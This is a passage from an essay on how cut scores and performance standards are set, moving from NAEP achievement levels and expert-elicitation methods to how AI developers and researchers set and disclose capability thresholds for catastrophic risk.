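The Council's critics could also question its evidence. According to *The Status of Achievement Levels*, an archived page on the levels' legal standing, the Council relied on earlier studies because it thought the process had not changed substantially since. Bourque's account of new training, feedback and descriptions suggests that the procedure had changed a good deal. But the panelists' basic task had stayed the same, so the older studies were still relevant to whether they could do it. The Council also admitted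 that it knew of no clearly proven alternative to the method it wanted to replace.

### Old cut scores on a changing test

The Board stopped using the Angoff method in 2005, when it adopted a new method, Mapmark, for grade 12 mathematics. It made the change partly because the test contained more kinds of item for which the Angoff method works poorly. It kept the 1992 cut scores for reading and for the lower grades of mathematics.

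By the time the National Academies reviewed the levels, the cut scores were more than twenty years old and the tests had changed. In 2009 the Board introduced a new reading framework and revised the descriptions of the levels, but did not reset the cut scores. The 1992 panel had never seen the revised descriptions, so even a perfect record of its meeting could not show that its cut scores matched them. The committee criticized the levels and their upkeep, concluding that the Board needed to do more work on the levels' validity and on how well they fit with the other parts of NAEP.

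The National Assessment Governing Board replied to Congress and the Secretary of Education in its *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). It then spent two years revising its 1995 policy and considered 73 public comments before adopting the new version in November 2018. NAESP's *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels* presents the evaluation as having "solidified the achievement levels' value", which is generous because the evaluation also called for more evidence of validity.

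Some of that evidence appears in the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, which covers alignment studies and comparisons of grade 12 mathematics results with the science and mathematics courses pupils took. The methods are still under discussion. *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021), a paper for the NAEP Validity Studies programme, considers hybrid methods and better ways to describe what pupils at each level can do.

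The reviewers found many of these faults in the organisers' own records. ACT had kept separate ratings for each item, so the reviewers could compare cut scores across item types. ACT had also recorded who gave each rating, so they knew that public members had been stricter in science. Longer meetings, pilot tests and descriptions written in advance addressed most of the complaints about Vermont. But eight years after Jaeger's warning to the Board, reviewers were still disputing whether panelists can predict how a borderline pupil will perform, and whether the levels were too high.

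## What a sound procedure cannot show

NAEP's organisers improved their procedure several times without settling whether the achievement levels were in the right place. A similar gap exists for every cut score, for reasons that can be set out in four steps:

1. A serious flaw in the procedure is a reason to distrust the cut score.
2. A sound procedure removes that reason.
3. A panel can follow a sound procedure and still share a mistaken belief that puts the cut score in the wrong place.
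4. So a sound procedure does not show that the cut score is in the right place.

A flaw in the procedure removes support for the cut score without proving it wrong. If a facilitator announced a preferred answer, the panel's figure may really be the facilitator's, but that answer may have been a good one. A sound procedure removes one reason to doubt the cut score, but the score may still be wrong, just as a witness who took no bribe may still have misread the number plate. In the altered-data experiment, the judges sat through orderly sessions and still moved their ratings towards figures that the researchers had falsified.

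No true cut score exists, so "the right place" needs a definition. In *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, Kane (1994) argued that interpreting a passing score rests on two assumptions: that the score reflects the performance standard, and that the standard is appropriate for the decision. He restated them for lawyers in *The Bar Examiner* (2002). Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A nursing panel may have a good description of safe dose calculation but overestimate what borderline nurses can do. Or it may match its cut score perfectly to a description that leaves out infusion rates, which nurses calculate every day.

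Kane considers a poorly founded performance standard a more fundamental problem than variation in the cut score, because without a clear standard there is no basis for choosing even an approximate cut score. Yet much of the complexity of formal standard setting serves to reduce that variation once the standard is fixed, so a panel can put a great deal of careful work into the lesser problem.

### How much a good record is worth

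Call a cut score well placed if it satisfies both of Kane's assumptions, at least roughly. Suppose that half of all cut scores are well placed, and that 90 per cent of those have good procedural records, compared with 60 per cent of the badly placed ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100 cut scores, the numbers would be:

| | Good record | Poor record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
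| Badly placed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A reader who knows nothing about a cut score should give it a 50 per cent chance of being well placed. A good record raises that chance to 60 per cent (45 out of 75), and a poor one lowers it to 20 per cent (5 out of 25).

The fall is three times as large as the rise because good records are three times as common as poor ones. Weighted by how common they are, the two results must average to the 50 per cent the reader started with, so the rarer result must change the reader's estimate more. Wherever most agencies keep good records, a poor record is stronger evidence than a good one, just as panelists' criticism is stronger evidence than their praise.

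How much a good record raises the chance that a cut score is well placed depends mainly on how often badly placed cut scores also have good records. If only 10 per cent of badly placed cut scores had them, instead of 60, a good record would raise the chance to 90 per cent. If 90 per cent had them, a good record would not change the chance at all. Nobody knows the real rate, because measuring it would require an independent way of identifying badly placed cut scores. But it is unlikely to be very low, since training, rounds and scripts guard against only some of the ways a panel can go wrong.

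Evidence from outside the procedure can add much more. Suppose 80 per cent of well-placed cut scores and 20 per cent of badly placed ones pass a follow-up study, regardless of how good their records are. Of the 75 cut scores with good records, 36 well-placed ones and 6 badly placed ones would pass, so the chance that a cut score is well placed would rise from 60 per cent before the follow-up to 86 per cent after a pass. A second audit of the same meeting would add far less, because it would mostly find the same good record again.

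### Four things left unproved

Even a perfect procedural record does not show whether panelists can make the judgment the method requires. Training records show that they understood the instructions, but people can understand a task and still do it badly. Katz notes that few researchers have tried to find out what drives panelists' decisions. The relevant evidence is a comparison between panelists' estimates and the results of real examinees near the cut score.

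The description of the required performance may also fail to match the real need. Kane's article in The Bar Examiner gives the example of police forces and fire services that once set minimum heights and weights for recruits. Courts threw out many of these rules because employers could not show a connection to performance on the job. A minimum height for pilots was an exception, because pilots have to see out of the cockpit and reach the controls. A fire service could have convened an excellent panel to choose between two minimum heights, and the panel's work would still have been useless. Evidence that a requirement matches the real need has to come from studies of the work and of what goes wrong when people do it badly.

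Even with a good description of competence, the test may measure something else. Nurses sit a written test of dose calculation in a quiet room, but on a ward they calculate doses between interruptions. If nurses who do well on the test often make mistakes at work, no cut score will separate safe nurses from unsafe ones. To find out, the board would have to compare test scores with observed performance on wards or in realistic simulations.

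A cut score set by a sound procedure may still strike the wrong balance between passing people who should fail and failing people who should pass. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018) explains that if the pass mark for lawyers is too low, clients suffer from bad representation, and if it is too high, capable lawyers cannot practise and clients may pay more or get less of an overworked lawyer's time. The harm can also fall unevenly across groups. A small rise in the pass mark may fail many more candidates in a group whose scores cluster around it, but hardly any more in a group that mostly scores far above it. Pass rates by group and records of harm to clients would help a board see the harms of each option, but someone still has to weigh them against each other.

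### Glass's objection

Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, thought the difficulty was more basic than missing evidence. His monograph *Standards and Criteria* (1976), which reached more readers through a journal in 1978, reviewed six ways of setting a cut score. Glass concluded that every known attempt to set one is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

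Glass complained partly about carelessness, but his main point was that skill comes in degrees. Anyone can recognise a person who cannot type at all, but no typing speed separates everyone who can hold a secretary's job from everyone who cannot. Toxicologists had abandoned the "minimal lethal dose" for a similar reason. No dose kills every animal of a species while a slightly smaller one spares them all.

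Glass also cited a study by Andrews and Hecht in which the same eight judges set pass marks for a 180-item professional examination by two methods. The pass mark was 46 per cent of the items with Nedelsky's method and 69 per cent with Ebel's, in which judges group items by relevance and difficulty and say how many in each group a borderline candidate should get right. Glass estimated, on rough assumptions about the spread of scores, that 63 per cent of candidates would pass under Nedelsky's method and 7 per cent under Ebel's. Because the same judges used both methods, a better choice of panel could not have closed the gap.

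Glass was also unimpressed by more mathematical methods. A statistician can find the cut score that minimises the total harm from wrong decisions, but only after somebody has decided how serious each kind of mistake is. In Glass's view, that decision is still arbitrary.

The usual reply is that a decision can be called "arbitrary" either because it rests on judgment or because someone made it on a whim. W. James Popham argued in 1978 that serious standard setting is arbitrary only in the first sense. *Defining Educational Standards and Determining Their Reasonableness* quotes him as wanting panels to rely on "decent collateral data, wide-ranging input from concerned parties" and a systematic effort to make sense of both.

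Popham's reply is correct but incomplete. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), Shepard accepted that standard setting can be careful and reasonable, but denied that this refutes Glass. People just above and just below a cut score remain "virtually indistinguishable", however carefully the panel chose the score.

Kane rejects Glass's blanket verdict that cut scores are arbitrary, because the purpose of some tests narrows the choice much more than that of others. If a job regularly involves lifting 50-pound loads, a requirement to lift 50 pounds is hardly arbitrary. A lifeguard has to be able to swim out and bring back a struggling person, although people may disagree about the distance. Kane finds mathematics tests for high school graduation much harder to defend. Future engineers need calculus and many other people manage with arithmetic, so the purpose of the test doesn't determine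 which level to require.

Kane and Kane compare setting a cut score to choosing the dose of a drug. If patients feel almost nothing below 30 units and get the full effect just above, the dose should be in the low thirties, or a little higher for certainty. If the effect rises gradually from 10 units to 50, anything from 30 to 40 may be reasonable. If it rises slowly across the whole range, the data provide little basis for choosing a dose. High-stakes examinations usually resemble the last case. The evidence can rule out extreme cut scores, but choosing among the remaining ones is a matter of judgment.

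A second reply to Glass is that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard would accept this only if people will be sorted into passes and fails anyway, and if the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from wrong classifications. Licensing clearly meets the first condition, because a board has to either license a nurse or refuse. Someone evaluating a school's teaching can instead report how pupils' results changed, without passing or failing anyone.

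Glass preferred to judge change in this way, and illustrated the danger of absolute standards with a Florida school district. The district had placed pupils with an IQ below 75 in special classes, but in 1975 it replaced this rule with a professional association's definition that combined several cut-offs. So few pupils fell below all of them that the special classes emptied and their pupils moved to ordinary classrooms, where teachers had neither the training nor the materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old rule. Glass would have reduced the share of pupils in special classes gradually, from 10 per cent to 8 or 7, and watched what happened. This is sensible advice for any agency that can adjust a cut score in small steps. It still requires a cut score, as Glass conceded, because someone must decide how large a change calls for action.

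### A fair panel that is wrong about a fact

In the 1996 teaching module *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek called the debate over Glass's paper "as short as it was intense". Testers went on setting standards without agreeing on a theory of what they were doing. Cizek's due-process definition offered a way to do this. Under this definition, an agency can at most be asked to derive the cut score by rational rules, apply it consistently and explain how it did so.

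Even when there is no single correct cut score, a particular cut score can still be wrong. A sound procedure is therefore not enough to justify one, though the view that it is enough is appealing because nobody can demand that an agency find a true cut score.

Suppose eighteen panelists all believe that a second nurse checks every dose and catches nine errors in ten. They would tolerate one wrong dose per 1,000 reaching a patient, so they describe a borderline nurse who makes ten errors per 1,000 doses and recommend a cut score of 29 to match. The panel is well chosen and well trained, nobody pressures the panelists, and the record is complete. But hospitals have cut staff, and the second nurse now catches only half the errors, so five wrong doses per 1,000 reach patients. To keep the figure at one, a borderline nurse could make only two errors per 1,000, and the cut score would have to be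 higher.

The panelists would reject their own cut score if they learned this, because it fails their standard of what is tolerable. A critic can therefore call the score wrong without claiming to know the true one.

A defender of the due-process view might answer that a rational procedure would have included looking up how many errors the second nurse catches. The panel's failure to look is sometimes a procedural flaw. But the board may have looked and found a respectable study that was out of date. The procedure was then rational in the sense that the board made a reasonable effort, and the cut score is still wrong. If a rational procedure instead requires the board's factual beliefs to be true, the record of the meeting cannot show that the procedure was rational, and someone has to check the facts elsewhere.

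A sound procedure can also be fair to candidates without protecting the public. A nurse who fails with 28 marks after fair treatment has no complaint about the procedure. A patient who receives ten times the right dose has, or should have, a complaint about the cut score, and fair treatment of the nurse does not answer it. Kane and Kane stress that licensing examinations are high-stakes for the public as well as for candidates. They ask for accepted procedures and consistent application, which fit the due-process view, but also for a standard that is not obviously at the wrong level, which is a requirement about the result.

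### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

How many errors a second nurse catches is a question of fact, and organisers can test how well experts answer such questions. Roger Cooke's method of structured expert judgment, also called the Classical Model, includes such a test. Its applications include nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

For each uncertain quantity, an expert gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The organisers also ask about quantities in the same field whose true values they know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. A good expert's range from the lowest figure to the highest should contain the true value about nine times in ten. An expert could achieve this by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how narrow they are. It multiplies the two scores and gives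 more weight to the experts with the highest results.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 49 such studies with 516 experts. Only 133, about a quarter, gave answers statistically compatible with the true values at the usual 5 per cent level.

An expert's poor score might be bad luck, since each expert answered only a limited number of test questions. To check, the researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. Each time, they dealt out all the answers to invented "experts", who might get one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences between experts are luck, the shuffled panels should look like the real one. But if some experts are consistently better, shuffling should mix their answers with those of weaker experts and lower the top scores.

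In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions. Only two or three studies would be expected to do so by chance, and the probability of chance producing 20 is less than one in ten trillion. This result holds for the collection as a whole, not for every panel in it. The researchers estimate that anyone who concluded that the experts truly differed in all 49 studies would be wrong about ten or eleven of them.

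Experts on the same panel usually go through much the same procedure, but Cooke and colleagues found that the best and worst experts in a study generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000 on the measure of statistical accuracy. Procedural evidence, such as a record of who attended, what training they received and how the organisers questioned them, could not have revealed such a difference.

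The researchers also checked whether the weights help by calculating them from 80 per cent of the test questions in each study and trying them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than an equal-weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy was slightly lower, but its narrower ranges more than made up for this.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that the model's central assumption is that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions that matter. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies in which it seemed not to. The test questions should therefore come from the same field as the real ones and have exactly the same form. Some specialists in expert judgment reject the method altogether.

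Once candidates have taken its test, the nursing board could adapt the idea by asking panelists how many of the nurses who scored between 28 and 30 answered a particular item correctly, then comparing their estimates with the results. This would show whether panelists can predict how nurses at a stated level perform, but not that nurses at that level ought to pass. The board could check estimates for nurses who scored between 34 and 36 just as easily.

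### Why values have no answer key

Suppose the board somehow learns how many of 1,000 candidates each cut score would misclassify:

| Cut score | Safe nurses who fail | Unsafe nurses who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 40 | 20 |
| 31 | 70 | 8 |

Raising the cut score from 29 to 31 fails 30 more safe nurses and stops 12 more unsafe ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, 29 is better, but 31 is better if passing an unsafe nurse is more than two and a half times as bad as failing a safe one (30 divided by 12).

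The numbers in the table are facts, although some would be hard to collect because nurses who fail do not go on to practise. Experts can estimate them, and organisers can test those experts' accuracy on similar figures from other examinations. But no hospital record contains the correct ratio for weighing the two mistakes against each other. The board could test how well panelists guess the ratio that earlier boards used, but that would only measure agreement with those boards. Facts can change a person's view of the ratio, for instance if most overdoses turn out to be harmless, but they cannot show that someone who knows them all and still prefers 3 to 2 is wrong.

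Being good at predicting facts does not entitle an expert to a larger say about values. Hospital pharmacists may be the best judges of how many errors a second nurse catches, and their estimates may deserve more weight, but they have no better claim than patients to decide how many errors are tolerable.

Ordinary ratings can mix facts with values, because some panelists enter how many borderline nurses should get an item right instead of how many would. If the board weighted whole cut scores by each panelist's accuracy, it would also give extra influence to the best forecasters' preferences. To avoid this, the board has to ask about facts and values separately and apply accuracy weighting like Cooke's only to the factual answers.

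## How AI capability triggers have been set, and what is on record

AI developers write most of the capability triggers that apply to their own models. They usually call these triggers thresholds and state them in words, so the triggers resemble performance standards more than cut scores. Someone has to choose the wording and, later, someone has to decide whether a model's test results satisfy it. Anyone affected by an AI model can ask the same questions about a trigger that a failed candidate asks about a cut score: who set it, how those people were selected, what instructions they had, how their judgments were combined into one decision, and what the organisation published.

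### What the developers disclose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a detailed record of changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. On a page updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective since 8 July, as current. That version has two triggers for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, and one for AI that automates research. The lower weapons trigger applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.

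The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to a trigger. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes.

But the policy names no panel and describes no method for choosing the triggers. Readers cannot tell from it how many people settled on "significantly help", whether they disagreed, or whether they had already seen the results of Anthropic's current models. A licensing board that published only its cut score and the names of the officials who approved it would fail most of Hambleton's twenty questions.

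The change log gives some reasons. In 2023 the policy had a trigger for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. A year later Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, explaining that the original had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company learned more about the threats. Few testing agencies have been as candid about their first cut scores.

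Anthropic also has a third party review, about once a year, whether it kept its main procedural commitments. In some cases, external reviewers must also examine the company's risk reports. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Those conflict rules would suit a standard-setting panel well, but they apply to the people who check Anthropic's risk assessments, not to those who choose the triggers.

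OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company said it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it explained that it had studied the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then looked for the lowest level of capability that would let a model play a part. This explanation outlines a method but omits who did the work and how they resolved disagreements.

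*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' triggers for cyberattacks and shows that they differ. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as running a whole attack against "reasonably hardened targets" without help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 trigger depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's trigger without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that the right cyber threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in its 2026 rewrite.

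Anterola and colleagues conclude that the companies produced their triggers "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". This is a fair description of the public record. The companies may have worked more carefully in private, but outsiders have to treat gaps in the record as gaps in the work, as the Oklahoma evaluators had to do with the study's technical report.

### Rewording a trigger and then reaching it

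In February 2026, Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged readers' point that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or only doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

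In July, Anthropic also clarified what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress. The pace has to be double both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so that the figure would now be 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. This would not count, because progress is no faster than before, even though it is double what it would have been without AI. To count, the pace in this example would have to reach 20 units a year.

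According to the change log, the trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new wording. The dated versions are valuable because they show which definition applied on any given day. They would be more valuable with a record of which recent models, if any, each rewording would have moved across the trigger.

Deciding whether a model has reached a trigger is a separate judgment from setting the trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research trigger then in force, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company stated in a financial filing that it had met the current trigger. The company based this on what it expected from future models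 and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows for this, because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. A licensing board would do something similar if it acted on the score it expected a candidate to get next year. Acting on a forecast can be sensible when waiting is dangerous, but an auditor would then need to know who made the forecast and how far their colleagues agreed.

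OpenAI made a comparable judgment in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cyber levels. OpenAI relied on internal tests and "expert assessments". A testing agency that followed Standard 1.9 would have to say much more about its experts. With the phrase "cannot rule out", OpenAI gave the public the benefit of the doubt, much as a board does when it raises a cut score to avoid licensing unsafe nurses.

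### A two-hour panel on malware

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have published studies in which panels of experts gave structured estimates of how much a given test result should change the expected harm. Anyone setting a trigger would want to know this, but the panels did not set one for any company.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to support claims such as, with 90 per cent confidence, if a model scores above X on a benchmark, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator that considered $1 billion intolerable could then use X as the cut score. The experts would supply the facts, and the regulator would still make the value judgment.

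Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malware. They invited twenty experts from think tanks, universities, research labs and governments. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two more left after the first hour. The researchers later discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of estimates. The paper names nine participants, one of whom, Pierre-François Gimenez, is also an author.

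The organisers told the panelists that the criminals would have a 25 per cent chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The panelists then considered five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in order of difficulty. The easiest had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the panelists estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and estimate alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

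The panelists worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. For four of the puzzles, their final estimates averaged as follows:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

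If a regulator wanted extra safeguards once the criminals' chance of success reached 50 per cent, Group A's estimates would place the trigger no higher than the 244-minute puzzle. Group B's average estimate for that puzzle was 17 percentage points below 50 per cent.

The groups had different reasons. Group A thought many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought puzzles are tidier than real malware work, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. Murray and colleagues note that Group B agreed more closely among themselves, but by the 244-minute puzzle it had only two members, who both answered 33 per cent. As with the two dental panels in Malaysia, an organiser who had run only one group would not have discovered the disagreement.

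The briefing lacked details that panelists asked about, including how well the target was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. One panelist lowered their estimate of the chance of success for the easiest puzzle from 75 to 30 per cent after the discussion. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles became steadily harder. The researchers recommend a more detailed scenario and more time to study it. A practice puzzle would also have given the organisers a chance to find, before any answers counted, the two people who had misunderstood the question.

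### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI's next panel had far more time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had joined similar studies. Nine took part, and the researchers call them a convenience sample. If the experts most worried about AI were also the most willing to spend weeks on the study, the estimates would be too high. The field is also small, and three of the March participants, Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda, co-wrote this later study.

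The panel considered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers divided the risk into ten factors, including the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per attack. They told panelists the value of each factor without AI. Panelists then made fifty estimates of how these values would change with AI, one for each factor at each of five levels of model ability. Each level was defined by the hardest benchmark task the model could complete.

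The study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each estimate, panelists gave the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Each panelist gave 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. The panelists first worked alone, then met online to discuss their differences, with experienced forecasters facilitating, and then estimated again alone. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and panelists did not have to agree.

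A computer combined the answers by repeatedly picking one panelist at random, drawing a value for every factor from that person's ranges and calculating the annual damage. Each calculation therefore used only one person's beliefs. Suppose one panelist expects 10 attacks costing $1 million each and another expects 100 attacks costing $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. Averaging the factors first would give 55 attacks at $5.5 million each, or about $303 million, and would hide how far apart the two panelists are. Every panelist had the same chance of being picked, whereas Cooke's method would have given more weight to the better forecasters.

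Panelists agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The difference may arise partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Some answers suggest that panelists were confused. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, which implies that AI would hinder the criminals. Another gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels of ability. The researchers also checked whether panelists gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across panelists and averaged 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else.

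Murray and colleagues advise against "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time". They publish the estimates so that other experts can identify where they disagree. For a developer choosing a trigger, the study is more useful as a worked example of a procedure than as a source of numbers, because it records how the researchers found the panel, what they asked it and how they combined the answers. The developers' own frameworks leave out all three.

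### Simulated panelists

The ransomware scenario was one of nine in the SaferAI study. Together the nine required thousands of estimates, more than the researchers could ask of experts, so for the other eight they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

The researchers also compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps grow when the model multiplies the factors. If two factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 91 per cent too low. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated figure.

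*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Five simulated experts estimate separately, a simulated mediator summarises their answers and arguments without attributing them, and the experts then revise their estimates. The paper reproduced three expert studies, including the SaferAI cyber study, which Mario Fritz also co-wrote.

Nobody can look up the true risk of an attack, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the scores of the others. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other systems. When they removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the panels had been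 using real knowledge of them. Hanea and Nane's doubt about whether skill carries over from test questions to real ones applies here too, because predicting a benchmark score is a different task from predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware study. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz treat such agreement with experts as supporting evidence. But the panel could not agree closely with both groups, and its agreement with Group A is no reason to think that Group A was right about criminals.

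It is also unclear whom a simulated panel represents. The invented experts included a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, but in the ransomware study their estimates varied more with the model used than with the expert. First estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between experts run on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same expert was run on different models. After the mediator's feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Replacing all five experts with identical forecasters changed the malware estimates by 3.0 points or less.

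A panel of this kind is therefore closer to one panelist answering five times than to five people. Adding more characters would make the average look more precise without reducing the error they share. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the spread within a panel understates the uncertainty, and they recommend comparing different models. If a developer's own model helped to set a trigger for that developer's products, the record should disclose this possible conflict of interest, as it would if a panelist were a head teacher whose school depends on the pass rate.

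Simulated panels look more useful for testing questions before people see them. One question in the ransomware study asked how much victims pay when they pay a ransom. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human ones. A careful human panelist could have misread the question in the same way, and testing it on simulated panels took none of the human panelists' time.

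### A common trigger with provisional numbers

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum trigger that applies to every company, with each company free to set stricter ones. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. They then adjust for how many people could use the model, since a model anyone can download offers more opportunities for harm than one limited to vetted customers.

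Four researchers chose the values in this calculation themselves, as they acknowledge. They call the values illustrative and say a mature version should replace them with estimates from an IDEA panel, records of real incidents and tests of safeguards. Some of the success probabilities are placeholders taken from the SaferAI ransomware study. The calculation therefore shows where a panel's judgments would go, but its results do not yet come from a panel.

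The results are very sensitive to these choices. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that a developer would have to cut public access to a highly capable model to about 1.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be to keep the added harm below $1 billion. But plausible estimates of the cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The same formula would permit 7.5 per cent of normal access at the low estimate and 0.75 per cent at the high one.

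The trigger they propose, which does not depend on these sums, is reached when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The researchers prefer this rule to a figure such as 5 per cent because anyone who chose a figure would have to defend it.

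However, the rule still contains a choice of this kind. A model reaches the trigger when the lower end of a standard confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, but with the interval the researchers chose, a single success is always enough. The cut score is therefore one success, and its strictness depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues rightly want evaluators to fix the number of attempts beforehand, but evaluators will also need to justify the number they choose.

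### What the law requires on paper

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Both laws define catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators have therefore made one of the value judgments, how much harm counts as catastrophic, but have left developers to decide which test results correspond to it.

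A developer could meet these duties without convening a panel or recording how its staff reached a figure. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for falling short of a minimum standard that applies to all developers.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its written trigger, but can examine how the company chose the trigger only if somebody kept records of that decision.

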